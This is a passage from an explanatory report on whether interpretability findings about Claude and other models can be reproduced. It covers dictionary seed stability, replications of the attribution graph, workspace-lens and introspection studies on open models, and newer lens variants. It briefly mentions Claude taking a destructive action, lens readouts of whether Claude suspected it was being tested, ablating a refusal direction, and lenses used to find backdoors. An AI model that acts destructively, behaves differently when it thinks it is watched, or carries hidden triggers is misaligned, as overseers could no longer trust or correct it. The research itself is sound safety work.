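| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
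| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU design is by far the most stable here, but it reconstructs activations less accurately. More training reduced the unstable share in the main setup, but it was still about 8% with 10 billion tokens.

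Deleting the unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, while deleting a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. The unstable features also tended to concern the surface of the text. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

Unstable features were not random noise, though. As a group, they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run. A small example shows how individual features can disappear while their region remains. Suppose one run learns three directions in a three-dimensional space:

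$$(1,0,0), \quad (0,1,0), \quad (0,0,1)$$

and another run learns

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Each direction has length 1, and the similarity between any direction in the first set and any in the second is either 2/3 or −1/3. None reaches 0.7, so no features count as shared under the matching rule. Yet both sets span the same space, and each can rebuild any activation the other can, if feature strengths are allowed to be negative.

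Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an explanation may hold at a higher level even when individual components change. A laboratory could therefore report that a behaviour depends on a certain subspace, and a second team could look for that subspace even if its dictionary divided it differently. The result would be harder to understand than "there is a feature for X", since the subspace may not have a simple label.

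### When a match is not the same feature

Two features can also point in similar directions and still behave differently, because the encoder determines when each one is active. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. The best decoder threshold for predicting which pairs would pass from their directions alone was 0.96, far stricter than the usual 0.7. The dictionaries came from only 4,000 images per setting, and language models may behave differently, but the result is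 a reason for caution about clamping experiments, because a second team could find a close match for the Golden Gate Bridge feature and get a different effect from turning it up.

Matching labels are even weaker evidence. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 Gemma 2 2B features with good descriptions, 82 were active on at most half of their new passages. On average, features in wider dictionaries were active on a smaller share of the new passages. Two features labelled "harmful requests" might therefore respond to different subsets of harmful requests.

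Recurrence also doesn't show that a feature's label is right, since every run might learn the same direction and every team might misdescribe it in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recurrence across runs and the meaning of a feature as separate claims that need separate tests.

### A finding that rests on five features

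Many published findings involve several features at once, and small losses multiply. Suppose a finding rests on five named features, and each has an independent 30% chance of returning in a second dictionary. The chance that all five return is

$$0.3^5 = 0.00243$$

or about 0.24%, roughly one run in 400. With the 75% average from GPT-2, the chance is 24%. If all five features are stable enough to return in 95% of runs, it is 77%.

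The features are probably not independent. Features that share a subspace may disappear together, because a run that divides the subspace differently can replace all of them. If the five always returned or disappeared as a group, the chance would be 30%.

Researchers also choose clear features to publish, and these may be more likely than most to reappear in a second run, since Paulo and Belrose found that features present in more runs had better descriptions on average. But features that are rarely active may be less likely to reappear. Song and colleagues found an average similarity between runs of 0.96 for features active on more than about 27,000 tokens per million, and only 0.51 for those active on fewer than 2.4 per million. The Golden Gate Bridge seldom comes up in ordinary text, and many of the features that interest safety researchers may be just as rare.

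Some findings don't need every feature to reappear. Researchers grouped related features by hand in the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs, and a "Texas" group could still be recognizable with several of its features missing. If each feature has the same 30% chance of reappearing, at least one of five would do so 83% of the time, though whether one is enough depends on the claim.

Anthropic could replace these guesses with a measurement by retraining one of its smaller dictionaries with a new random seed and reporting which published features reappear. Song and colleagues argue that such checks matter most when the data is private, because a feature that keeps reappearing is less likely to be an accident of one run, and readers have no other way to rule out such accidents.

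### Probes and lenses

Researchers choose a probe's target before training it, which removes much of this ambiguity. A common choice of probe is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Its loss is convex and has a single lowest point, so two teams with the same activations, labels and penalty will get practically the same probe from any starting values. A simpler probe subtracts the average activation on true sentences from the average on false ones, a calculation that involves no randomness. Probes that contain small neural networks may turn out differently when teams use different starting values.

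A recipe is therefore a much better substitute for a probe than for a dictionary, as long as it includes the labelled examples. Teams that write their own true and false sentences may get different probes, because the true and false sentences in one team's set might also differ in length or topic. Probes may also work better than dictionaries for a property researchers can name in advance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a comparison in which plain logistic regression beat probes built on dictionary features when data was scarce, labels contained errors, and the test data differed from the training data. A dictionary is still more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label.

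The Jacobian lens is an average with an explicit formula, so two teams that use the same model and the same kind of text should differ only by sampling error. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent prompts, so going from 100 to 1,000 prompts cuts it by a factor of about three. Using a different kind of text can also change the average. The seed experiments described here tested only dictionaries, so the case that probes and lenses are reproducible rests on their mathematics, not on repeated runs.

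### When the company retires the model

A second team also needs the model, and production models are soon retired. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, fourteen months after publishing its study of the model, so customers can no longer even prompt it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps reproduction possible, but only for Anthropic's staff and any outsiders it gives access to.

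A reproduction needs more than preserved weights. Someone would have to get the old model running with tools that can read its activations, and Anthropic's research code depended on internal systems, which change. Anthropic would also have to keep the original dictionary, because retraining on the preserved weights would produce a different one that might lack some of the features in the paper. A promise to preserve publicly released models may not cover models trained only for an experiment, such as those deliberately taught to misbehave, because they were never released.

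A team that gets access a year later may be studying a newer version of the model. If a published feature is missing from its dictionary, either the update or the new training run could be responsible. Training two dictionaries on each version would help to separate these causes. Suppose two runs on the old version share 50% of their features, and a run on a lightly updated version shares 45% with each of them. Most of the mismatch between versions would then come from dictionary training, not the update. This comparison works only if the update is small enough that both versions use the same coordinates and the laboratory can still run the old version.

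## Do findings from closed models reappear in open ones?

Outsiders who cannot rerun a study of Claude can look for the same effect in an open-weight model. Researchers have done this for the attribution graphs, for the workspace paper, and for Anthropic's finding that Claude can sometimes notice changes to its own activations. The basic effects have mostly reappeared, but several more specific ones have not. These failures are hard to interpret because the open models differ from Claude and are usually smaller.

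### How much a stand-in result should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that Claude plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A team looks for the same planning in an open-weight model. If the claim about Claude is true, the team has a 60% chance of finding the effect. If the claim is false, it still has a 10% chance, perhaps because of a flaw in the test. Bayes' rule combines the reader's earlier confidence with the new evidence. After a success, it gives

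$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = 0.96$$

and after a failure

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 0.64$$

A successful replication multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 6, while a failed one divides them by only 2.25, so the claim is still more likely true than false after a failure. Failure is weaker evidence because even a true claim would fail this test 40% of the time. The open model might be too weak to do the task, or might do it differently. The replicating team might also have made a mistake or used a worse dictionary than the original researchers had.

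A second, independent failure would lower the reader's confidence to 0.44. In practice, two failures on small models probably share a cause, so the second should lower it less.

A failed replication is more informative if the team first shows that the stand-in can do the task and that the team's code works. If these checks raised the chance of finding a true effect to 90%, a failure would lower the reader's confidence to 0.31. Success means little if the test is easy to pass for the wrong reason. If a false claim had a 50% chance of passing, success would raise the reader's confidence only to 0.83.

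Replicating a finding on an open model provides almost no evidence about claims that concern a single incident in a closed one, such as why Claude took a particular destructive action. The replication is about as likely to succeed whether the claim is true or false, so neither result should change the reader's mind.

### Attribution graphs

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research published *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report on attribution graphs in open-weight models. By then, the method had at least three implementations: the circuit-tracer library, a separate library from EleutherAI, and Goodfire's internal code. Separate code makes it less likely that a programming error explains a shared result. But the report is not independent of the original work, because some of its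 authors were also lead authors on the Claude 3.5 Haiku study. Lin (2025) also writes in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method properly.

The Dallas example is the clearest success. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", as Claude 3.5 Haiku had on a similar prompt. The graph also had shortcut paths that led straight from Dallas to Austin. Lin tested the explanation by suppressing groups of features. The model answered "Texas" without the "capital" group, and "Albany", the capital of New York, without the "Texas" group. Adding a feature for California produced "Sacramento". All three results fit the proposed steps and are much stronger evidence than the graph alone.

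Other results were less clear. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", the models appeared to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with dedicated rhyme features. The landscape report leaves open whether the models really combine rough rules this way or the transcoder split one feature into several. Researchers at Goodfire examined how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number. They found sensible features, such as one that suppresses numbers below 11, but also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

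The report concludes that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though the mechanisms in these small models were often less "exciting" than in Haiku. It does not give a success rate, and readers cannot tell how many of the Haiku paper's ten investigations anyone repeated, or whether the method gave insight on a larger or smaller share of prompts than the quarter reported for Haiku. In many cases, error terms made up too much of the graph for the researchers to trace the important steps.

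A replication that uses the same method can also reproduce the method's mistakes. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show something like a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of inputs. The landscape report suggests that transcoders may break up structures like the helix, because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry. If so, graphs for Claude and Gemma would both show lookup tables even if neither model used one. Repeating a study with a different method is a better check. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the case studies using a model's own neurons in place of learned features, and obtained analogous results. The finding in that case study is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

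### The workspace paper

The most thorough replication of the workspace paper is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. It appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of commentaries that Anthropic published with the paper. Nanda works for a competitor and ran his own experiments, but Anthropic invited him to comment and gave him an advance draft.

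The team computed a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, whereas Anthropic had used 1,000 prompts. The team also wrote new test sets suited to Qwen's abilities.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept that the model is about to report | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Comparing the lens across layers | Similar bands of layers, but less distinct |
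| Telling the model to keep a topic in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Reading words that contain typos | Replicated |
| Reading associated concepts | Poor scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
| Swapping the intermediate step in two-step facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
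| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counts the association test as a success despite its poor scores, because it accepted only one correct answer and he saw relevant words ranked well above others in the individual examples he read. His reasons are plausible, but a sceptic could fairly count the result as a failure.

The results on two-step facts matter more. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out France and then Paris. In Claude, swapping the country changed the answer more than swapping the capital did at some layers. This is good evidence that the model had worked out the country by then but not yet the capital. In Qwen, swapping the capital always had the larger effect. The directions for France and Paris may be similar, so that changing one partly changes the other. Nanda suspects that he could not tell these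 explanations apart because his questions were too easy.

Nanda believes the central claim, that models keep intermediate results in a shared space that the lens can partly read, and says he replicated it. He is less sure that the finer details hold across models. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed in Qwen, although they were among those he found especially convincing in Claude. He says the failures may be due to experimenter error or to Qwen being a weaker model. They are a reason to be somewhat less confident in the claim, but not to reject it.

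*JLence*, a from-scratch implementation that runs on a laptop, tested smaller models (Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B). Its author worked from a blog post about the method, so the near-exact matches it reports are usually with the post's numbers, not Anthropic's. It claims to reproduce five of six findings. That count is generous, because one of the five is a check that the code is correct and its author calls another anecdotal.

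One clear success involved a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did. Swapping France for China also changed several answers at once, as it had in Claude. The capital became Beijing, the language Mandarin and the continent Asia.

A swap aimed at France should not change answers about Germany. After the swap, Qwen2.5 7B gave "Beijing" a probability of only about 0.5% as Germany's capital, but in Gemma 2 9B that probability rose to 72%. The swap in Gemma had apparently replaced something like "European country", which makes the changed answers about France less impressive.

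The selectivity finding failed outright to replicate. Anthropic had reported that removing the workspace directions damages deliberate reasoning much more than routine abilities. When *JLence* removed 40 workspace directions from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, performance on multi-step reasoning fell by 36%, but removing an equally large random set lowered it by 32%. Performance on routine abilities fell by 17% without the workspace directions and by 43% without the random ones. A swap from Spanish to French also had a broader effect than in Claude. Claude named a French author but continued the passage in Spanish, while Gemma switched the passage to French as well.

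*JLence* suggests that selectivity appears only in much larger models. But its procedure also differed from Anthropic's, which used a more elaborate method to choose the directions separately for each input. Running Anthropic's procedure on the same Gemma model would show whether the procedure explains the different result. Nanda's model was three times larger, but his list does not include this test.

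Very small models may be generally unsuitable for testing this paper's findings. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the logit lens matched or outperformed the Jacobian lens in the middle layers, and the attempt on GPT-2 mentioned earlier failed.

The spider example in the Hugging Face article *J-Space* is a more limited test, because it covers a single prompt and relies on Anthropic's code and a lens that Neuronpedia had already computed. It shows that the released tools work, but the article does not repeat the intervention that makes the Claude result convincing, in which replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 legs to 6.

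*J-space, open models*, by Elie Bakouch, goes beyond the original paper's experiments. Bakouch had some ideas after reading that paper, then let an AI agent suggest more and run the experiments almost autonomously. He warns that he is not an expert and that the designs may not make sense to someone who is. He published the data, so others can check the calculations, but correct calculations would not show that the experiments were well designed.

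One of his measurements bears on whether a lens comes out the same each time. At each layer, the lens provides one direction per token. He took 4,096 common tokens, subtracted the average direction, and made the results the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{V}$. The table $\mathbf{K} = \mathbf{V}\mathbf{V}^\top$ then records how strongly each pair of directions aligns. The similarity of two lenses $A$ and $B$ is

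$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle \mathbf{K}_A, \mathbf{K}_B\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{K}_A\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{K}_B\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two tables have the same pattern. The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the tables' overall sizes. Rotating all the directions together does not change a table, so the measure also works between models with different coordinates. Two independent fits of the same model scored about 0.997. This supports the mathematical argument that a recipe is enough to rebuild a lens, at least when a team has the model. Different models scored only about 0.5 to 0.7 at matching depths, so a lens for Qwen is a rough guide at best to the one for Claude.

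Bakouch also tested whether the middle layers keep influencing the output over many tokens, as the word "workspace" might suggest. In 128-token texts, the effect of a small change in one such layer seemed to level off, and was still 56% as strong at a distance of 96 tokens as at 12. Much of this apparent persistence came from using short texts. When he measured again on 4,096-token texts, the figure for a Qwen model fell to 26%, and the effect kept declining.

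The workspace paper also checked the lens against natural language autoencoders by comparing how often each suggested that Claude suspected a test. Nanda takes their agreement as modest support for both, but notes that they could share errors because both rely on how the model represents its vocabulary. He is not confident enough in the autoencoders to treat their answers as correct. His assessment is expert opinion, but outsiders could attempt a replication with the autoencoders released for Qwen, Gemma and Llama. They would need texts for which they already know what the model represents, so that they could count both missed and invented details.

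### Can models notice changes to their own activations?

In the experiments behind *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic told Claude that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and then did so on some trials. To inject a concept, researchers subtract the model's activations on neutral text from those on text about the concept. This gives a direction $\mathbf{v}$, which they add to the activations while the model runs:

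$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said that it detected an injected thought and went on to name it correctly. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so the paper argues that the detection must happen inside the model.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), at the University of Texas at Austin, repeated Anthropic's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts that included the original 50. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its usable answers and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported one on trials without an injection, but the team ran only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

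The models were much worse at naming the concept. At their best layers, Qwen named it correctly in 14% of usable answers and Llama in 13%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. The correct names may come from the injection itself, since adding a direction for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread".

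Their controls show that such a test can easily succeed for the wrong reason. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when they asked whether another model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. The researchers then focused on layers without this problem, but even there an injection could make Qwen accept absurd claims. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates stayed below the detection rate at the same layers, so some of the effect seems specific to the question about injected thoughts.

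In a smaller model, this bias towards answering "yes" may explain all of the apparent detection. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and at first found that it seemed to detect injections with up to 97% accuracy. They then made the same injections while asking factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the strongest setting in the first layer, the injection moved the model's scores towards "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and 3.22 on the factual ones. Across all settings, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

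*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a similar control on the same model and draws the opposite conclusion. The control question is whether the model believes that 1+1=3, and the score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The scores for the two questions again had a correlation of 0.999, and the control's average was close to zero, which the paper presents as evidence against a bias towards "Yes". However, a general bias would make both scores move together. A score of zero also means that "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, whereas a model that confidently rejected 1+1=3 would score well below zero. The reported figures therefore fit Hahami and colleagues' explanation better than the paper's own.

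Hahami and colleagues give two possible reasons why their result was negative and Anthropic's was positive. The ability may appear only in larger models, or the test may need stricter controls. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B has some access to the injections. When they applied an injection to one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, it chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A tendency to say "yes" cannot explain that result, and a team that ran only the yes/no test would have missed this ability.

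Training can also hide an ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and its Fellows programme, tested whether Gemma 3 27B could detect 500 injected concepts. At one injection strength, the model detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. The researchers suspected that training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses true reports, so they removed a direction associated with refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. Testing only the unmodified model would have underestimated how much it could detect.

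The study is not independent of Anthropic, but using open-weight models made it possible to compare stages of training, which outsiders cannot do with Claude. The developer of OLMo 3.1 32B publishes versions from each stage. The early versions were no more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't. The version trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was the first to tell the difference. This suggests that this kind of training may produce the ability, and Anthropic could check whether the same is true of Claude.

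The effect of the prompt also varies between models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 3.3 70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while the same kind of information helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A prompt that works on Claude could therefore fail on an open model that has the same ability.

Even a clear replication does not establish what the model is detecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Anthropic's design, an injection and an unusual internal state always occur together. They added a third condition in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook this for an injection, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may therefore notice that something is odd without specifically monitoring their own activations.

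Singh and colleagues write that they could not replicate the Claude study directly because the model is not accessible outside Anthropic. The prompt condition requires only text, so outsiders could still try it on any Claude model that Anthropic serves. If Claude often reported an injection when there was none, that would weaken the stronger interpretation. Only someone with access to Claude's activations could compare those answers with its answers to real injections.

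### What AI agents can rebuild

When a laboratory withholds its code, another team has to write its own from the paper. AI coding agents have made this much easier for some methods. Nanda reports that an agent given the workspace paper replicated the Jacobian lens "pretty well". The paper's appendices helped by providing implementation details and tests for checking the result. Neuronpedia lists a beta tool by Zach Goldfine for replicating interpretability papers.

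The lens is well suited to replication because it has an explicit formula and needs little computing. Computation is proportional to the number of prompts, so using 25 instead of 1,000 cuts it by a factor of 40, and Nanda notes that even ten work almost as well. *JLence* computed the full matrices for a 7-billion-parameter model in about 13 minutes on a laptop. Nanda's team took about an hour to run four prompts for Qwen3.5-397B on eight H200 processors, but did little checking of the result.

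Training transcoders takes a lot of computing power and can take a lot of storage, even when the code is free. The landscape report estimates that storing the activations of a billion tokens from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take more than 130 terabytes. Researchers can avoid this by storing only a small batch at a time, and an agent can write the training program, but they still need processors to run the model and train the transcoder.

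Agents also make it easy to produce wrong results. Nanda recommends checking that a new lens performs well and reading some of the results by hand, especially if an agent worked mostly alone. He found it harder to get an agent to implement the tests correctly than to build the lens. Bai and colleagues also found failures in a mostly AI-written sample of projects.

Rebuilt code is good enough for applying a method to another model, but it is a poor substitute for the original code when results differ. If researchers using rebuilt code find no rhyme planning in Qwen, the original code might help them check whether the rebuilt version contains a mistake.

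Agents cannot rebuild missing weights from a paper, because the weights depend on the training text, its order, the random starting values and every later stage of training. Developers of closed models publish little of this, and even an agent that had all of it would need the computing power to retrain the model. The API does not provide the missing weights either, since even Carlini and colleagues recovered only a small part of a production model through it.

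An agent could train an open-weight model on Claude's answers to imitate Claude. But two models can produce the same text from different activations, as the rotated residual stream example showed, so anything researchers found inside the imitation would be a result about another stand-in for Claude.

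## How has the choice of what to release shaped later research?

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 influenced later research mainly through the methods used to build them. OpenAI's paper described the TopK design, which Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all used in their experiments on random seeds. Outside researchers studied the two dictionaries themselves only by reading the example texts online, because they had nothing else to work with.

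Many studies use released dictionaries, but those dictionaries belong to open-weight models, so the studies don't show the effect of releasing a dictionary alone. If Anthropic had published its largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, outsiders still could not have applied it to a prompt, because they had no access to the model's activations. The later research therefore depends at least as much on open weights as on open dictionaries.

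### Gemma Scope and the negative results

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, contained more than 400 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. Together they had over 30 million features, about as many as Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary alone. DeepMind estimated that the project used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, an amount few universities could afford. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and included transcoders.

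Other researchers built directly on these files. The first circuit-tracer graphs for Gemma used Gemma Scope's transcoders, and the study of pruning tested the official dictionary for Gemma 3 1B. Such uses are hard to count because a study may cite the dictionaries without using them, and download figures are often missing. Hugging Face, for instance, does not track downloads of Neuronpedia's collection of Jacobian lenses.

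Some of the most useful results were negative. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. DeepMind had made the autoencoders itself and could have run the test without publishing them. The release matters because others can repeat the comparison or design a fairer one.

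The results of such comparisons can depend on how they are set up. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study on Gemma in which classifiers built on dictionary features did better than a baseline that used the model's activation at the last token. In a second study, the baseline combined information from all the tokens, and the dictionary features had a smaller advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the two studies may also have differed in their data and classifiers.

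The gap was larger when researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B reply in a chosen language. A direction computed directly from the model's activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while a similar direction computed through a dictionary scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers (20 and 25), which may explain part of the gap.

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested how well they locate the part of a model that carries a particular variable. The best method learned the location from labelled examples, which gave it an advantage over dictionary features. But dictionary features also did no better than the model's own neurons, which require no extra training. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders on eight measures, including practical tasks such as making a model forget something. They argued that most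 earlier work had relied on stand-in measures of unclear practical relevance.

Casper had wanted comparisons of this kind from Anthropic in 2024, and researchers have now made them for several open models.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained dictionaries on the activations of a randomised model instead of a trained one. In several settings, the usual interpretability scores were similar for both models, so a good score does not show that a dictionary has found something the model learned. Running this control requires the weights, so only the developer can do it for a closed model.

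### From the Jacobian lens to the J++ lens

Follow-up work on the Jacobian lens came much faster. Anthropic published the lens in July 2026, and other researchers soon asked why it mostly returns meaningless fragments in early layers. Either those layers contain little that a model could put into words, or the lens fails to read them.

Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, suspected the lens. A Jacobian lens for layer $\ell$ averages a product of matrices, one for each later layer. Leaving out token positions, this is

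$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{D}_L\,\mathbf{D}_{L-1}\cdots\mathbf{D}_{\ell+1}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{D}_k$ describes how a small change going into layer $k$ alters what comes out, and $L$ is the last layer. An early layer has more matrices in its product, so there are more places for errors to build up. The R-lens keeps the product but changes how each $\mathbf{D}_k$ is computed, using three rules from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation.

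All three rules make a step's slope, multiplied by its input, equal its actual output. They apply to different operations:

- Many models pass numbers through the function $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. At $z=-2$, the output is about −0.24. The true slope there is about −0.09, and multiplying it by −2 gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens uses $\sigma(-2)\approx 0.12$ as the slope, which gives −0.24.
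- Some steps multiply two numbers. For $3\times 4=12$, ordinary slopes credit each input with 12, for a total of 24. The R-lens gives each input half.
- Normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so doubling the vector changes nothing and its ordinary slopes give a total of zero. The R-lens treats the divisor as a fixed number, which restores the right total.

Only the slopes that the lens averages change, and the model's own computation stays the same. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* is a download page with matched pairs of lenses for comparison. It states that the lenses were made with Anthropic's released code, using 25 prompts for each lens.

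To compare the R-lens with the Jacobian lens, Blank and colleagues used questions similar to those in the workspace paper's appendix. Each question has a known intermediate concept, such as Mars for "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". They recorded how often this concept appeared among each lens's top ten words. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but in the others it did better, by a margin that grew with model size. The margin was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them on each token. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens ranked "Japan" highly on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not until layer 14.

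A word that appears so early might only be associated with "sushi" and play no part in the answer. Blank and colleagues therefore removed the direction for the intermediate concept and measured the loss of accuracy on 30 two-step questions, sampling each answer eight times. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens direction. This is good evidence that the R-lens finds directions the models use, although 30 questions is a small set.

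The DeepSeek result needs more caution. Some parts of that model process every token, and the R-lens multiplies their influence by a constant. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* records that the team tried several values and kept the best one, 4. The ordinary lens had no such constant to adjust, so if the team chose the value on the same questions it used for the comparison, the reported advantage is somewhat too large.

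The result is also relevant to Claude, whose early layers likewise gave mostly uninterpretable readouts. Based on their work with open models, Blank and colleagues call the idea that early layers contain nothing readable "clearly false". Anthropic could fit an R-lens to Claude to find out whether its early layers also contain readable content.

The next improvement came from inside Anthropic's own circle. In the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde had developed on Anthropic's Fellows programme. The original lens gives every source position in the text the same weight, and some positions have very noisy slopes. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a separate matrix $\mathbf{J}_\ell^{(k)}$ for each cluster $k$. The difference is then in how the matrices are combined:

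$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \sum_k p_k\,\mathbf{J}_\ell^{(k)} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{J}^{++}_\ell = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{J}_\ell^{(k)}$$

In the original lens, $p_k$ is the share of positions in the cluster. In the new one, the weights $w_k$ are learned, and in practice they mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. This helps because a few bad positions can reverse the sign of an average. If a matrix entry is 1 for 95% of positions and −20 for the other 5%, its plain average is −0.05. Giving the cluster containing the bad positions a weight of zero restores the 1.

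The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's modified slopes and filters out spurious words afterwards. It is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original lens in existing programs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They released code, finished lenses and a demonstration on Qwen 3.6 27B.

Others had been working on the same problem. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (August 2026) proposed keeping only the pairs of positions with the strongest influence on each other and treating the rest as noise. The J++ lens selects for quality, which is different from strength. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers a reason why averaging works. It splits each matrix into directions that many contexts share and directions specific to one context. Averaging favours directions that stay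 the same across contexts and over different distances in the text, especially if small changes along them grow from layer to layer.

By late 2026, there were enough lens variants that newcomers needed a guide. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) explains a family of them and points readers to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses that try to read the workspace. A common benchmark is valuable because the R-lens and J++ lens posts both report tests that their own developers ran. It is most important for the J++ lens, whose weights are learned and might suit the kind of question used to learn them. A benchmark built around single-word answers would still miss part of the problem, because each of these lenses ranks single tokens and many concepts take several. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (August 2026) studies this problem and examines both the Jacobian lens and the R-lens.

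Other projects used the lens as a component. *REVEAL* (2026), which studies the internal states of AI agents as they work through tasks, uses fitted lenses obtained elsewhere instead of computing its own, and cites both Anthropic's code and Neuronpedia's files. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) uses lenses to search for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, and covers both the original lens and the J++ lens.

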